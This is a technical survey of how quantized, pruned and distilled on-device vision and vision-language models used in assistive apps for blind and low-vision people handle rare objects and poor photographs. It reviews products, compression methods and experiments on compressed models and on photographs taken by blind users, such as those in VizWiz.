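# Reliability of on-device AI for blind and low-vision users: how compressed models fail on rare inputs

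## What on-device visual assistants do and how their models are made small

Visual assistants are apps and wearable devices that turn a camera image into speech, sound or vibration for blind and low-vision (BLV) users, meaning people with no sight or with sight that glasses cannot correct enough for daily tasks. They read print aloud, identify products, describe scenes, locate doors and warn of obstacles. For years the more capable ones sent every picture to a company's servers. Makers are now shifting this work to on-device models, which run on the user's own phone or wearable without sending images to a server. A phone has far less memory and power than a data center, so these models are usually compressed, meaning that engineers have made them smaller or reduced the computation they need, with some loss of precision. The worry is that this loss causes errors mostly on inputs that ordinary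 tests rarely include, such as an unfamiliar package, a dark and tilted photograph or an image from a failing camera, and that a user who cannot see the scene is unlikely to notice them.

*From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 studies, cites estimates of about 43 million blind people worldwide and 295 million with moderate to severe vision impairment. It traces navigation aids from the white cane and the guide dog, which many people still use and trust, to recent portable devices. The cane samples only the ground, so it misses a low sign or a branch at head height, and neither cane nor dog can read text. Later electronic devices could detect an object 80 centimeters ahead but not identify it. Neural networks then added recognition, at first through cloud servers and more recently on portable hardware.

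### The tasks and the products

Reading text is the most widely available function. Lookout, an Android app, has one mode for any print in view and another for full pages, with spoken guidance on framing, according to Google's *Use Lookout to explore your surroundings*. Microsoft's *Seeing AI app launches on Android* lists two similar "channels" in Seeing AI, Short Text and Documents. On the iPhone, the VoiceOver screen reader and the Magnifier app both read print through the camera, and Point and Speak reads the words under the user's finger, for example on a microwave keypad.

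To identify products, Seeing AI scans barcodes and uses beeps to guide the user toward them. Lookout's Food labels mode accepts either the barcode or the front of the package. Barcodes include a check digit, so a scanner usually rejects a misreading, but a model that recognizes packaging can return its best guess for an unfamiliar package. Be My AI, in the Be My Eyes app, answers questions about any photograph, including photographs of products, but Be My Eyes tells users in *Using Be My AI* not to scan medicines or read dosages with it.

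Scene description depends on a vision-language model (VLM), which relates images to text and, in its generative form, writes descriptions and answers questions. Be My AI and the Envision app's scene description both work this way. Apple (2026) announced the same for VoiceOver and Magnifier, where the user presses a button, asks what the camera sees and can ask follow-up questions. Microsoft's *Enabling multimodal functionality for Phi Silica* (2025) presents a small on-device model that describes pictures on a computer screen for screen-reader users. Word and PowerPoint had relied on cloud models for this.

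Two mainstream apps, Lookout and Magnifier, help users find doors. Lookout's Find mode searches for an object from a fixed list that includes doors and windows, and on most phones gives its direction and distance. According to Apple's *Detect doors around you using Magnifier on iPhone*, Magnifier's Door Detection feature gives feedback that quickens as the user approaches a door, and also describes how the door opens, whether it is open and what any sign on it says. In the same guide, Apple tells people not to use Door Detection for navigation.

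Obstacle warning is the least settled of the tasks. Magnifier uses sounds and vibration to signal nearby people and furniture on devices with LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance. Lookout's Explore mode names objects around the user, but Google keeps it in beta and says it is less accurate than the other modes. Neither Apple nor Google offers these functions as safety equipment. In *Hear what’s on your screen and around you with VoiceOver on iPhone*, Apple advises against relying on recognition for navigation, in high-risk situations or wherever the user could be harmed. Dedicated devices have mostly stayed in the laboratory. Zandi and colleagues cite a review by Belli and colleagues in which none of 75 systems had advanced beyond the prototype stage.

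### Where the models run

Makers explain what a feature does more fully than where the computation happens. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of generative models, uses both the phone and remote servers behind one interface. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, it first checks whether the phone can handle a request. It can pass more complex requests to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers that run larger models and do not keep the data. Seeing AI ran its basic functions on the phone and used the cloud to describe whole scenes and read handwriting, according to a 2017 report from The Verge, reposted by Techyes. That division may have changed since.

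| Product or feature | Tasks | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Magnifier, Detection Mode | Doors, people, furniture, text | Device |
| VoiceOver and Magnifier descriptions with Apple Intelligence | Scenes, products, text, questions | Device or cloud, depending on the request |
| Google Lookout, Food labels | Products | Device, after a download |
| Google Lookout, other modes | Text, scenes, doors, objects | Google's guide does not specify |
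| Envision (2026), scene description in the phone app | Scenes, text, questions | Can run on the device |
| Envision Glasses, Instant Text and Scan Text | Text | Device once the user turns on Offline Mode |
| Be My Eyes, Be My AI | Scenes, products, questions | Cloud |
| Microsoft Seeing AI | Text, products, scenes | Both, as of 2017 |
| Microsoft Phi Silica | Images on a computer screen | Device |

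When a product uses both on-device and cloud models, the user may not know which one has answered. In *What's new with voiceover on iOS 27?*, Ozer (2026) reported that Apple's new image descriptions needed an internet connection in an early test version, but another tester in the same discussion believed they ran on the phone. Apple lets users export a log of requests sent to Private Cloud Compute, but the log is a data file that has to be opened in a text reader, so it is of little use to someone in the middle of buying a ticket from a machine. Envision Glasses do not switch to offline reading when the network drops; the wearer has to choose it. Envision notes that offline scanning lacks layout detection, so the glasses can read a two-column menu differently offline.

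Apple now lets independent developers' apps pass images to the on-device model that powers Apple Intelligence. Several assistants may come to depend on the same compressed model, and a weakness in it would then affect all of them.

### Why makers move models onto the device, and what limits them there

Envision gave privacy, delay and poor connections as its reasons for releasing on-device scene description in April 2026. Privacy is a reasonable concern for people who need help reading their post. Be My AI sends photographs to OpenAI, keeps descriptions for 30 days by default and asks users not to submit sensitive personal or financial information. Apple, by contrast, promotes its new descriptions for scanned bills and personal records. Delay matters most when the user or an object is moving, since a warning about a bollard is useless once the user has reached it. A cloud assistant also stops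 working without a connection, as in a basement or abroad without roaming, while a local one still answers, though not always correctly.

Memory is the first limit, because a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, have to fit alongside the operating system and other apps. A model with 2.2 billion weights needs 8.8 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, 2.2 gigabytes at 8 bits and 1.1 gigabytes at 4. In *Towards Blind and Low-Vision Accessibility of Lightweight VLMs and Custom LLM-Evals*, Baghel, Rathore and colleagues (2025) ran a model of this size on a cheap phone with 6 gigabytes of memory. One run took about 33 minutes with 32-bit weights and a little over three minutes with 8-bit weights. The shortage of memory probably explains much of the difference, and even three minutes is too slow for a person waiting at a door. The experiment tested compression on a real phone, but it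 used existing video collections and had a language model grade the descriptions, so it gives no direct evidence about rare inputs or BLV users. The makers' pages describe products for BLV users but give no measurements of compression or of rare inputs.

Heat and battery life set the other limits. A phone has no fan, so the system slows the processor when it gets hot, and a model that keeps up in the first minute may lag by the tenth. A typical VLM also has to fetch most of its weights from memory for each word it generates, which drains the battery. Describing an occasional photograph uses little energy, but continuous obstacle detection on glasses, which have very small batteries, is much harder to sustain.

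### How engineers make a model small

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 in place of 16 or 32. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so many distinct weights have to share one. The usual rule converts each original number x into an integer q:

q = clip(round(x/s) + z)

Here s is the step, the distance between neighboring representable values, and z is the integer that represents zero. Dividing x by s converts it to steps, rounding gives the nearest whole step, and clipping replaces any integer outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. To use the number later, the device computes s(q − z), which is close to x but seldom equal to it.

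Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1, the integers run from −7 to 7 and z is 0. The step is then 1/7, or about 0.143. Weights of 0.40 and 0.48 are 2.8 and 3.36 steps, so both round to 3. Both then convert back to 3/7, about 0.43, and the difference between them is lost. With 8 bits and integers from −127 to 127, the same weights become 51 and 61 and convert back to 0.402 and 0.480. The largest possible rounding error, half a step, falls from 0.071 to 0.004.

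Outliers make this harder. If one weight in the group is 3, the engineer can keep the range at ±1 and clip that weight to 1, or widen the range to ±3. Widening the range increases the step to 0.43 and rounds every weight with a magnitude below about 0.21 to zero. A common remedy is to give each small block of weights its own step, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its block.

Many schemes also quantize activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for each image. Engineers often set the range for these values by running a set of sample images. An image unlike the samples can produce activations outside that range, and clipping them to its limits removes differences that later layers use. Rounding can also change the answer when two scores are close. If a model scores "soup" at 9.1 and "paint" at 3.0, an error of 0.2 would not change the answer, but on an unfamiliar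 tin the scores may be 4.2 and 4.1, and the same error could reverse it. Quantization is therefore likely to cause more trouble on rare inputs, though experiments are needed to measure how much.

Pruning removes weights or whole parts of a network that seem to matter little. The simplest method deletes the weights closest to zero, then retrains the rest to make up for the loss. Scattered deletions save storage but add little speed unless the chip can skip zeros, so engineers who need speed tend to remove entire channels or layers, which leaves a smaller, ordinary network. When engineers judge importance by average error over a large set of images, a part of the network that helps with one image in ten thousand appears to matter very little and may be pruned.

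Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Given a photograph, the teacher might assign 0.70 to "soup tin", 0.25 to "bean tin" and 0.05 to "paint tin". Those proportions carry more information than the label "soup tin" alone, because they show which objects resemble each other. A typical training objective is a weighted sum, (1 − a)·H(label, student) + a·H(teacher, student), where H measures how far the student's probabilities are from the target and a sets the weight on the teacher's outputs. The student learns to imitate the teacher only on the training images, so if those include no foggy street crossings, it isn't trained to match the teacher on them.

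Engineers can design a smaller model from the start by using fewer layers, narrower layers or a lower image resolution. One widely used technique splits a convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image, into two steps that need less computation. A standard 3 × 3 layer with 128 input and 128 output channels has 147,456 weights. Filtering each channel separately and then mixing the channels takes 17,536, about an eighth as many. Lowering the resolution saves still more computation, but small print on a package may become unreadable before the model processes the image. Engineers combine these methods, so a single product may contain a small model that learned from a larger teacher model and was then quantized to 4 bits.

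### Unusual inputs, and who notices the error

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the model was trained on, in its content or in how it was captured. Even a perfect photograph can show rare content, such as a regional brand of rice, a revolving door or a scooter lying across the pavement. Some products deal with this by narrowing the task. Lookout's Currency mode accepts only US dollar, euro and Indian rupee notes, not coins. A VLM has no such restriction, and can produce a fluent description of something that was absent from its training data.

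Unusual capture means an ordinary object in a bad picture. Google warns that poor lighting, blur, low resolution and occlusion affect Lookout's image descriptions. Glare and poor framing are similar problems. BLV users encounter these conditions often because framing and focusing a shot are visual tasks. A blind person may send a photograph with a thumb over the label, which a sighted person would notice and delete.

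Faulty hardware is a separate source of corrupted data, since the object and the user's aim may both be normal. A damaged sensor can add stripes to the image, a failing LiDAR unit can report the wrong distance, and a memory fault can alter the model itself. In the 8-bit example, the device stores the weight of 0.40 as 51, or 00110011 in binary. If a fault flips the leading bit, the stored value becomes −77 in the standard signed format, and the network uses a weight of −0.61.

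Assistants can detect some failures and tell the user. Lookout alerts the user when it finds no text, and Be My AI prompts for another picture when the first is too dark or out of focus. The dangerous failures are silent ones, in which the output is wrong but nothing indicates an error. A sighted person who hears "closed door" while looking at an open one discards the answer at once. A blind user may have no other information about the door, and the synthetic voice sounds the same whether the model's confidence was high or low.

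Blind users check an assistant's answers by touch, smell, memory and context, and surveys and trials have begun to measure how often this works. These checks are more reliable in some situations than others. A user can quickly find an open door by hand, but can't tell a tin of peaches from a tin of tomatoes by touch without opening it. Taking a second photograph helps if blur caused the mistake, but much less if the model never learned the object, because the same model processes both pictures. Asking another person is a more independent check. Be My Eyes lets users call a sighted volunteer from within a Be My AI conversation, but the call requires an internet connection, which on-device models are meant to work without.

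## Controlled experiments on what compression changes

A compressed model usually makes somewhat more mistakes than the original. The difference in average accuracy is easy to measure, but it is harder to find out whether the extra mistakes fall evenly across all inputs or mostly on certain kinds. A user's experience with common objects is a fair guide to how the model will do elsewhere if the extra mistakes fall evenly, but both that experience and a test set of ordinary pictures are misleading if they fall mostly on unusual objects or poor photographs. Researchers have studied this by comparing compressed and original models on the same images, and many of the experiments include unusual inputs. Two teams used photographs taken by blind people, but none of the experiments had blind participants.

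### The images that pruned networks get wrong

By 2019 engineers could delete, or "prune", most of an image classifier's weights and lose only a few points of accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) investigated which images accounted for the loss. They worked mainly with ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Even without pruning, two networks that start from different random weights disagree on some images, so comparing one pruned network with one original would confuse the effects of pruning with chance. The team therefore trained 30 unpruned networks and 30 more at each level of pruning. For every test image, they compared the most common label among the unpruned networks with the most common label among the pruned ones, and collected the images where the two differed.

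Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6% and changed the most common label on 5,136 of the 50,000 test images, about one in ten. Hooker and colleagues also compared each class's accuracy with the overall accuracy and found a statistically significant shift in 637 of the 1,000 classes. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. These shifts are hard to see in average accuracy because each class makes up only a thousandth of the test set. A network that stopped recognizing one class altogether would lose at most a tenth of a point.

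Eighty-five volunteers then described 1,230 of the images without knowing which ones had caused disagreement.

| What the volunteers reported | Images where the label changed | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| More than one object | 59% | 40% |
| An object easily confused with other classes | 44% | 9% |
| A wrong or inadequate official label | 20% | 9% |
| A drawing, sculpture or other abstract version | 6% | 3% |
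| Blur, noise or other corruption | 14% | 14% |

Multiple objects and near-identical classes are familiar problems for BLV users, who may point a phone at a crowded shelf or at two flavors of the same soup. But the images that pruning affected tended to be hard already. The unpruned networks labeled 40% of them correctly, compared with 81% of the rest. The official label was doubtful for a fifth of the affected images, so some of the changed answers were not really errors.

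ImageNet is of little use for studying rare objects, because most of its classes have similar numbers of training photographs. The evidence on rarity came from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the disagreements disproportionately involved people with attributes uncommon in the data.

Some of the disagreement is background variation. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32, which should hardly affect any answer, changed the most common label on 2,019 images and shifted 58 classes significantly. With 1,000 classes and a significance threshold of 5%, chance alone would produce about 50 such classes. 8-bit quantization changed the most common label on only slightly more images (2,093 or 2,193, depending on the method), but it shifted 119 or 144 classes. Pruning 90% of the weights had a much larger effect than chance can explain.

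Hooker and colleagues also tested pruned networks on artificially damaged images. At 90% pruning, accuracy fell from 49.8% to 44.7% on out-of-focus images and from 69.5% to 64.1% on images with altered brightness, slightly more than the four points lost on clean images. On images with shot noise, the speckle that appears when little light reaches a sensor, accuracy fell from 43.8% to 30.8%. Heavy pruning therefore seems a greater concern for pictures taken in dim rooms than for slightly unfocused ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the unpruned networks got under 1% right. The pruned networks lost 60% of that accuracy, or about 40 images out of 7,500.

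Standard test sets can also miss disagreements between a compressed classifier and its original. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that three 8-bit models disagreed with their originals on at most 0.62% of the standard images. But an automated search that repeatedly altered images found inputs that the two models classified differently in all 21 of the study's model pairs.

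### Pruning that improves robustness

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier researchers had blamed compression for the faults of particular pruning methods. They compared six methods on five networks, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights, and tested the pruned networks on small images with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Two traditional methods, including the gradual one that Hooker's team had used, again made the networks less robust. Methods based on the "lottery ticket" idea often made them more robust than the unpruned originals.

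The idea is that a large network contains a much smaller one that would have trained well by itself. In one version, engineers train the network, delete the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, then train again and repeat. This gave moderate gains in accuracy and robustness. In another, they search a randomly initialized network for a subset of connections that already works, without ever training the weights. This gave larger gains in robustness, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy. Networks that began with more weights withstood heavy pruning better.

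To check that the result did not depend on the kinds of damage tested, Diffenderfer and colleagues added wave patterns of different frequencies to the images, from broad gradual bands to fine pixel-level stripes. Networks pruned from random weights had lower error rates than the originals at nearly every frequency, in some cases by 50 percentage points. Traditional pruning increased error rates by up to 10 percentage points at some frequencies.

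This is good evidence that pruning doesn't have to make a network less tolerant of noise and blur. It has little bearing on how pruned networks handle unfamiliar objects, because the damaged images still showed the ten classes the networks had learned. The pruning also removed individual weights scattered through the networks, which seldom makes a model faster on a phone.

### Quantization and CLIP-type models

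*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest of these experiments. It used ten models of the same type as CLIP, which converts an image and a piece of text into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. To classify an image, such a model compares it with a caption for each possible class and picks the best match. It doesn't write descriptions, but many generative VLMs use a CLIP-type model to process the image.

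The team applied 16 quantization methods. Half convert a finished model, and the other half are forms of quantization-aware training, which continues training the model while imitating the rounding so that the weights can adapt to it. The weights had 8, 6 or 4 bits, and the activations always had 8. Some versions quantized only the image half of the model, and others quantized the text half too. With repeats, this produced about 8,640 models and more than 700,000 test runs.

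**Calibration.** The team grouped answers by stated confidence, measured the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the gaps. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 80% of them are right, the gap is 10 points. Calibration improved in nearly 40% of 20,160 runs with 8-bit weights and activations, and both calibration and accuracy improved in 8.5%. These shares are surprisingly high for a lossy process, but calibration did not improve in most runs.

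Models trained on carefully selected images often became better calibrated after quantization, because rounding reduced extreme confidence. For models trained on LAION, a large, noisy web collection, calibration error rose by 49%. Bouguerra and colleagues argue that noisy data uses up a model's capacity, leaving none spare to absorb rounding errors. To test this, they deleted weights at random, and the models that degraded most also degraded most under simple quantization (a correlation of 0.91). One small model trained on filtered data degraded less under quantization than a larger one trained on LAION. The explanation is plausible, but the study covers only ten models, which also differ in design, so the effect of the data is hard to isolate.

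Much of the damage to calibration is cheap to repair. A CLIP-type model turns its match scores into probabilities with a formula that contains one adjustable number, the scale a:

p(i) = exp(a·s(i)) / Σ exp(a·s(j))

Here s(i) is the match score for class i, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose two classes score 0.30 and 0.25. The model picks the first class at any positive scale, but it is 99% confident with a scale of 100 and 73% confident with a scale of 20. Quantization changes the scores, so the old scale no longer suits them. After the team refitted the scale on sample images with captions, the fully quantized models had an average calibration error of 1.1%, against 6.9% for the full-precision originals. The comparison favors the quantized models because the originals kept the scale from their first training. The result also does not show that confidence would stay accurate on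 inputs unlike the samples.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** A model can flag an out-of-distribution input if it tends to give such inputs lower confidence than familiar ones. For some models and methods, quantization made this separation clearer. The largest gains came from ConvNeXt, a convolutional image network, but only when runs that lost 2% or more of their accuracy were excluded. Across all 8-bit runs, ConvNeXt's average detection score changed by −2.6% to +0.1%, depending on the method. In the runs that lost less than 2% of their accuracy, it rose by 2.5% to 18.3%. Developers can apply the same filter to their own quantized models, but they should not expect quantization in general to improve detection.

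**Noise and natural changes.** Quantized models that passed the same 2% filter were on average 8.9% more accurate than their originals on images with added noise or blur, or with changed brightness and contrast. This gain is relative, so an accuracy of 50% would rise to about 54.5%. The quantized models did slightly worse than the originals on natural shifts, such as sketches, artworks and unusually difficult photographs.

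The compressed models also relied more on misleading background cues. Bouguerra and colleagues tested them on photographs of animals in typical and atypical surroundings, and measured the gap as the drop in accuracy divided by accuracy in typical surroundings. A model that is right 80% of the time in typical surroundings and 60% of the time elsewhere has a gap of 25%. With the simplest quantization method, the gap widened by 2.6 points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. The best method rotates the data mathematically before rounding it, which spreads outliers over many values and allows a smaller rounding step. With this method, the gap stayed about the same at 8 bits but grew by 4 points at 4 bits. This is the study's most worrying result for BLV users, who may need an assistant because something is where they do not expect it.

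These experiments cover compression and unusual inputs, but not blind users or their photographs. The team simulated the rounding on data-center processors, so a phone's software could behave differently.

### The spectral account

Bouguerra and colleagues offer one explanation for both the gains and the losses. They took the features that each model computes just before its output and separated them into components, ordered by how much each varies from image to image. Earlier research suggests that the leading components represent broad properties such as overall shape, and that later ones represent texture and fine detail, along with noise. For each component k they then compared the signal with the rounding error, in decibels:

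ratio(k) = 10 · log10(signal power in k / error power in k)

Rounding adds roughly the same amount of error to every component. If the error power is 1, a leading component with a power of 100 has a signal-to-error ratio of 20 decibels and remains clear. A late component with a power of 1 has a ratio of 0 decibels, so the error is as large as the signal. In the experiments, the ratio fell steadily from the first components to the last. Quantization therefore tends to preserve broad structure and blur fine distinctions.

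Noise also mainly affects the fine components, so a model that relies on them less should be less affected by noisy pictures. But it should have more difficulty telling two similar animals apart, or separating an animal from its usual background, because these tasks depend on small differences. When the team tested one CLIP model, the first eight components supported correct classification better after quantization than before, while those beyond the 64th supported it less well.

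This explanation fits the results, but the cause is not yet established. Many of the gains appeared after quantization-aware training, which adds both rounding and further training. Comparing against a full-precision model given the same extra training would show how much the rounding contributes. If the explanation is right, compression could cause problems for reading labels and identifying products, where two packages may differ by only a few letters or a colored stripe.

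### Generative models at 8, 4 and 3 bits

The models that describe scenes to BLV users are generative, and three experiments from 2026 compressed such models. Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*, quantized two models with 7 and 8 billion weights and asked them questions about pictures. Eight-bit weights left accuracy almost unchanged, and 4-bit weights lowered it by at most about two points. At 3 bits, one model's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 64.0% with a simple method and to 71.2% with a method that uses sample data to choose the rounding.

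The team then tested the models on deliberately difficult questions and on VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people. Accuracy and the usefulness of the confidence scores declined roughly in proportion to the losses on ordinary images. The team concluded that quantization "amplifies but does not fundamentally alter" the effect of unusual inputs. This is the clearest support for the view that compressed models fail more often but in the same ways.

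However, averages can conceal changes in individual answers. *GHOST-Q* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) compared the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of three models, each with about 8 billion weights, answer by answer. The 4-bit version of one model, Idefics3, scored 0.4 points higher than the original on a general test. On a separate test of whether a named object is in the picture, 4-bit compression turned 257 right answers wrong and 145 wrong answers right. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, but 402 of 9,000 answers changed. Every version came from the same trained model, so differences between training runs cannot explain these changes, whereas they can explain the results for some of Hooker's images.

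Across 36 comparisons, Rehman and Shafique found ten statistically significant changes, five improvements and five losses. The significant changes on the object test just described were all losses, while those on another test of whether objects were present were all gains. A slight shift toward answering "no" could produce this pattern if the two tests differ in how many of the named objects are present, but the published totals are not detailed enough to show whether this happened. The models in these comparisons chose between fixed answers, whereas an assistant usually answers in its own words. When the researchers asked for open descriptions, 88% reached the length limit, so the experiment gives no reliable rate of invented objects in such descriptions.

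Results on VizWiz also vary by model and by what engineers quantize. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested three models with several methods in *Beyond Reconstruction Loss in Post-Training Quantization*. The scores below are percentages for one established method.

| Model | Original, 16-bit | 3-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 58.7 | 59.9 | 55.0 |
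| InternVL2-8B | 60.7 | 59.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.9 | 64.9 | 59.0 |

All three models did worse with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations than with 3-bit weights and full-precision activations, so the number of bits per weight is a poor guide on its own. Only Qwen2-VL seemed to do particularly badly on poor photographs, losing almost ten points on the blind users' photographs and between three and six on each of the other four tests. LLaVA-OneVision lost most on charts, and InternVL2's losses were more even. A maker therefore could not safely predict how compression would affect results on BLV users' photographs from another model's results, or from the same model's results on ordinary pictures.

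Kang and colleagues also quantized one part of a model at a time and found that rounding some parts slightly improved its predictions on sample data. They used these results to decide which layers needed the most careful fitting, and their method raised Qwen2-VL's score in the last column to 62.9%. None of the three experiments broke down its results by how common the pictured object was. Kurz's and Kang's experiments cover both compression and blind people's photographs, while Rehman and Shafique's covers only compression.

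### A small model against a compressed large one

When a device has limited memory, its maker may have to choose between a model that is small by design and a larger one that is heavily quantized. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared SmolVLM2, which has 500 million 16-bit weights, with a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL, which has about 7 billion weights. SmolVLM2 needs about 1 gigabyte of memory and the quantized Qwen2.5-VL about 4.5. Each model answered 2,000 questions about pictures from the VQAv2 dataset and wrote captions for 2,000 photographs from the COCO dataset.

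The larger model answered 55.6% of the questions correctly and the smaller one 47.8%. They scored about the same on captions, at 91.0% and 92.2%, but a caption counted as correct if it shared one meaningful word with the reference, so "a dog on a sofa" would count as a correct description of a man on a sofa.

Erol then had GPT-4o, a large language model, classify 100 failures from each model on each set. On COCO, 47% of the small model's classified errors involved missing the main object, against 17% for the large model, which more often named the right object but described it wrongly. On VQAv2, 20% of the large model's classified errors were answers typical of such scenes but wrong for the picture, against 4% for the small model. Such errors would matter to a blind user because a plausible guess is harder to catch than an irrelevant one. The percentages exclude spatial mistakes and errors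 that fitted no category. The categories are tentative because GPT-4o received only the text of the question, the reference and the answer, and could not check whether an object was really visible.

The most striking difference came from a question with a false premise. After a model had correctly identified something in an image, Erol asked whether it was true that the image did not show it. On COCO, the small model wrongly agreed in all 100 trials and the large model in 14. On VQAv2, the figures were 98 and 51. A BLV user might well ask a similar question, such as whether it is true that no car is coming, and a model that always agrees would give a dangerous answer if one were.

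Whether the small model failed to understand "not" is less clear, because it may say yes to any question in that form, and the experiment included no matching questions whose correct answer was yes. On VQAv2, the inserted answer could also be a number or a "yes", which would make the question nonsense. The small model did better on two other negative questions on VQAv2, by 94% to 47% and by 99% to 56%, although a reply passed if it merely left out the earlier answer. Across all four question forms, the large model scored 4.5 points higher on VQAv2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

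The two models differ in size, precision and design, so comparing them cannot show what compression did. Erol acknowledges this and tried to separate the factors with a blur test on 100 images. Blur lowered the 4-bit large model's accuracy from 100% to 97%, while the 16-bit version of the same model stayed at 97%. Erol reads this as a sign that quantization increases sensitivity to blur by three points. But he had chosen images that the small model and the 4-bit model both answered correctly, so the 4-bit model was guaranteed to start at 100% and could only fall. The 16-bit version had no such guarantee, and both ended at 97%. The whole effect also amounts to only three images, so the test gives almost no evidence that quantization made the model worse at handling blur. The study covers small and compressed models and one kind of poor image, but not rare objects or blind users.

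### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. In Bouguerra's experiments, finished models lost more than 5% of their accuracy in 62% of tests with the simplest conversion, but in under 6% of tests when the conversion included rotation. *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) gives an example from outside vision, a small network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types. Removing 80% of the weights from every layer seriously damaged 17 of the types. The first layer had only 192 weights and kept 38, and leaving that layer intact prevented nearly all of the damage. This does not explain Hooker's results, because the usual software for that kind of pruning already leaves the first layer intact. But it means that a loss in particular classes may be a fault in the procedure, which an engineer can fix, rather than an unavoidable result of making the model smaller.

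The degree of compression also matters. Eight-bit weights usually do little harm, 4-bit weights give mixed results, and at 3 bits the outcome depends heavily on the model and method. Rounding the activations can do more harm than removing another bit from the weights. A paper that reports on "quantization" at 8 bits is therefore weak evidence about a phone model at 4 bits.

A model with spare capacity can lose more before its answers change, but even a very large model can do badly if too much of it is removed. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on pictures of office objects from one source, such as a shopping site, and tested them on pictures from another, such as a webcam. They pruned several networks down to 4.5 million weights. The one that began with 11 million averaged 66% accuracy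 on the new sources, while the largest, which lost more than 90% of its weights, averaged 20%. Small networks trained by distillation did much better than pruned ones, and networks quantized to 8 bits did best. These results are compatible with Diffenderfer's finding that larger networks withstand pruning better, because his team removed the same percentage of weights from each network, whereas Shen's pruned them all to the same final size.

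The effect of compression may depend most on the kind of unusual input. Noise and blur hide fine detail in a familiar object, so a model that relies less on such detail can perform better. An unfamiliar package or an object in an unexpected place may be recognizable only by its fine detail. Most of the favorable results for compression involve noise and blur, and most of the unfavorable results for quantization involve changes in content or setting. Heavy traditional pruning is an exception, since it made networks much worse at handling noise. A blind person's photograph can combine poor image quality with unfamiliar content or an unfamiliar setting, and none of these experiments varied the two problems separately.

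Such an experiment could compress one generative model in several ways and compare each version with the original, answer by answer. The photographs would show common and rare objects, each both well and badly captured. The researchers would also need to match the common and rare objects by how often the original model gets them right, because the images that pruning affected in Hooker's work were already hard before pruning. If the compressed versions still lost more accuracy on the rare objects, rarity itself would be adding to the damage from compression. If the losses were equal, difficulty alone would explain the damage on rare objects, and a maker could estimate it from difficult pictures of common objects, which are much easier to collect.

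## Tests on photographs taken by blind people

Most of the pictures in the compression experiments came from sighted photographers, and software added much of the blur and noise. Photographs taken by blind people are a more realistic test of a visual assistant. Researchers have tested many models on them, but few of the tests isolate the effect of compression. Sighted researchers or scoring programs, rather than the photographers, judged whether the answers were right.

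### The VizWiz collection

The largest source of these photographs is VizWiz, a phone app through which blind people could send a picture to remote workers and ask for a description or the answer to a question. In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) examined 39,181 of the pictures, 83% of which came with a question. The users wanted the information for their daily lives and typically waited nearly two minutes for it.

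Five paid online workers labeled each photograph. Each worker described it in a sentence or reported that the content was unrecognizable, then chose any faults from a list. A label counted if at least two of the five chose it.

| Label | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| Bad framing, with part of the subject missing | 55.6% |
| Blur | 41.0% |
| Rotation | 17.5% |
| Too dark | 5.6% |
| Too bright | 5.3% |
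| Obstruction, such as a finger over the lens | 3.6% |
| Content unrecognizable | 14.8% |

Chiu and colleagues also report that 51.6% of the photographs have some fault. This is lower than the figure for framing alone because, under the two-vote rule, the 51.6% leaves out every photograph that at least two workers called faultless, even if two others complained about its framing. Some of the faults in the table are therefore slight enough for careful observers to disagree about them.

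Some less common faults do more damage than the most common ones. Workers could not recognize the content in just over 40% of the photographs with bad lighting or an obstruction, but in only 8.3% of the rotated ones, because a person can turn the picture. Small print is harder to read. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Davis and colleagues in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medication packages were legible.

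### Why ordinary photographs become unusual inputs

Developers train vision models mainly on pictures from the web. Uploaders had usually judged these pictures good enough to share, and Chiu and colleagues note that the makers of popular datasets typically removed the remaining poor ones. A photograph that may be normal for a blind user, such as a blurred shot of a cereal box with half its name out of frame, is therefore out of distribution for a model trained this way.

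In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences for 25 versions of CLIP, the model that matches images with text. They used two sets of pictures from BLV users. For the first, ORBIT, 67 people filmed 486 objects with their phones. The second was 8,900 VizWiz photographs that Bafghi and Gurari (2023) had assembled in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* to test image classifiers. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues compared CLIP's results on these sets with its results on two ordinary web collections. CLIP always chose from the same number of object names, so no collection was easier just because it offered fewer choices.

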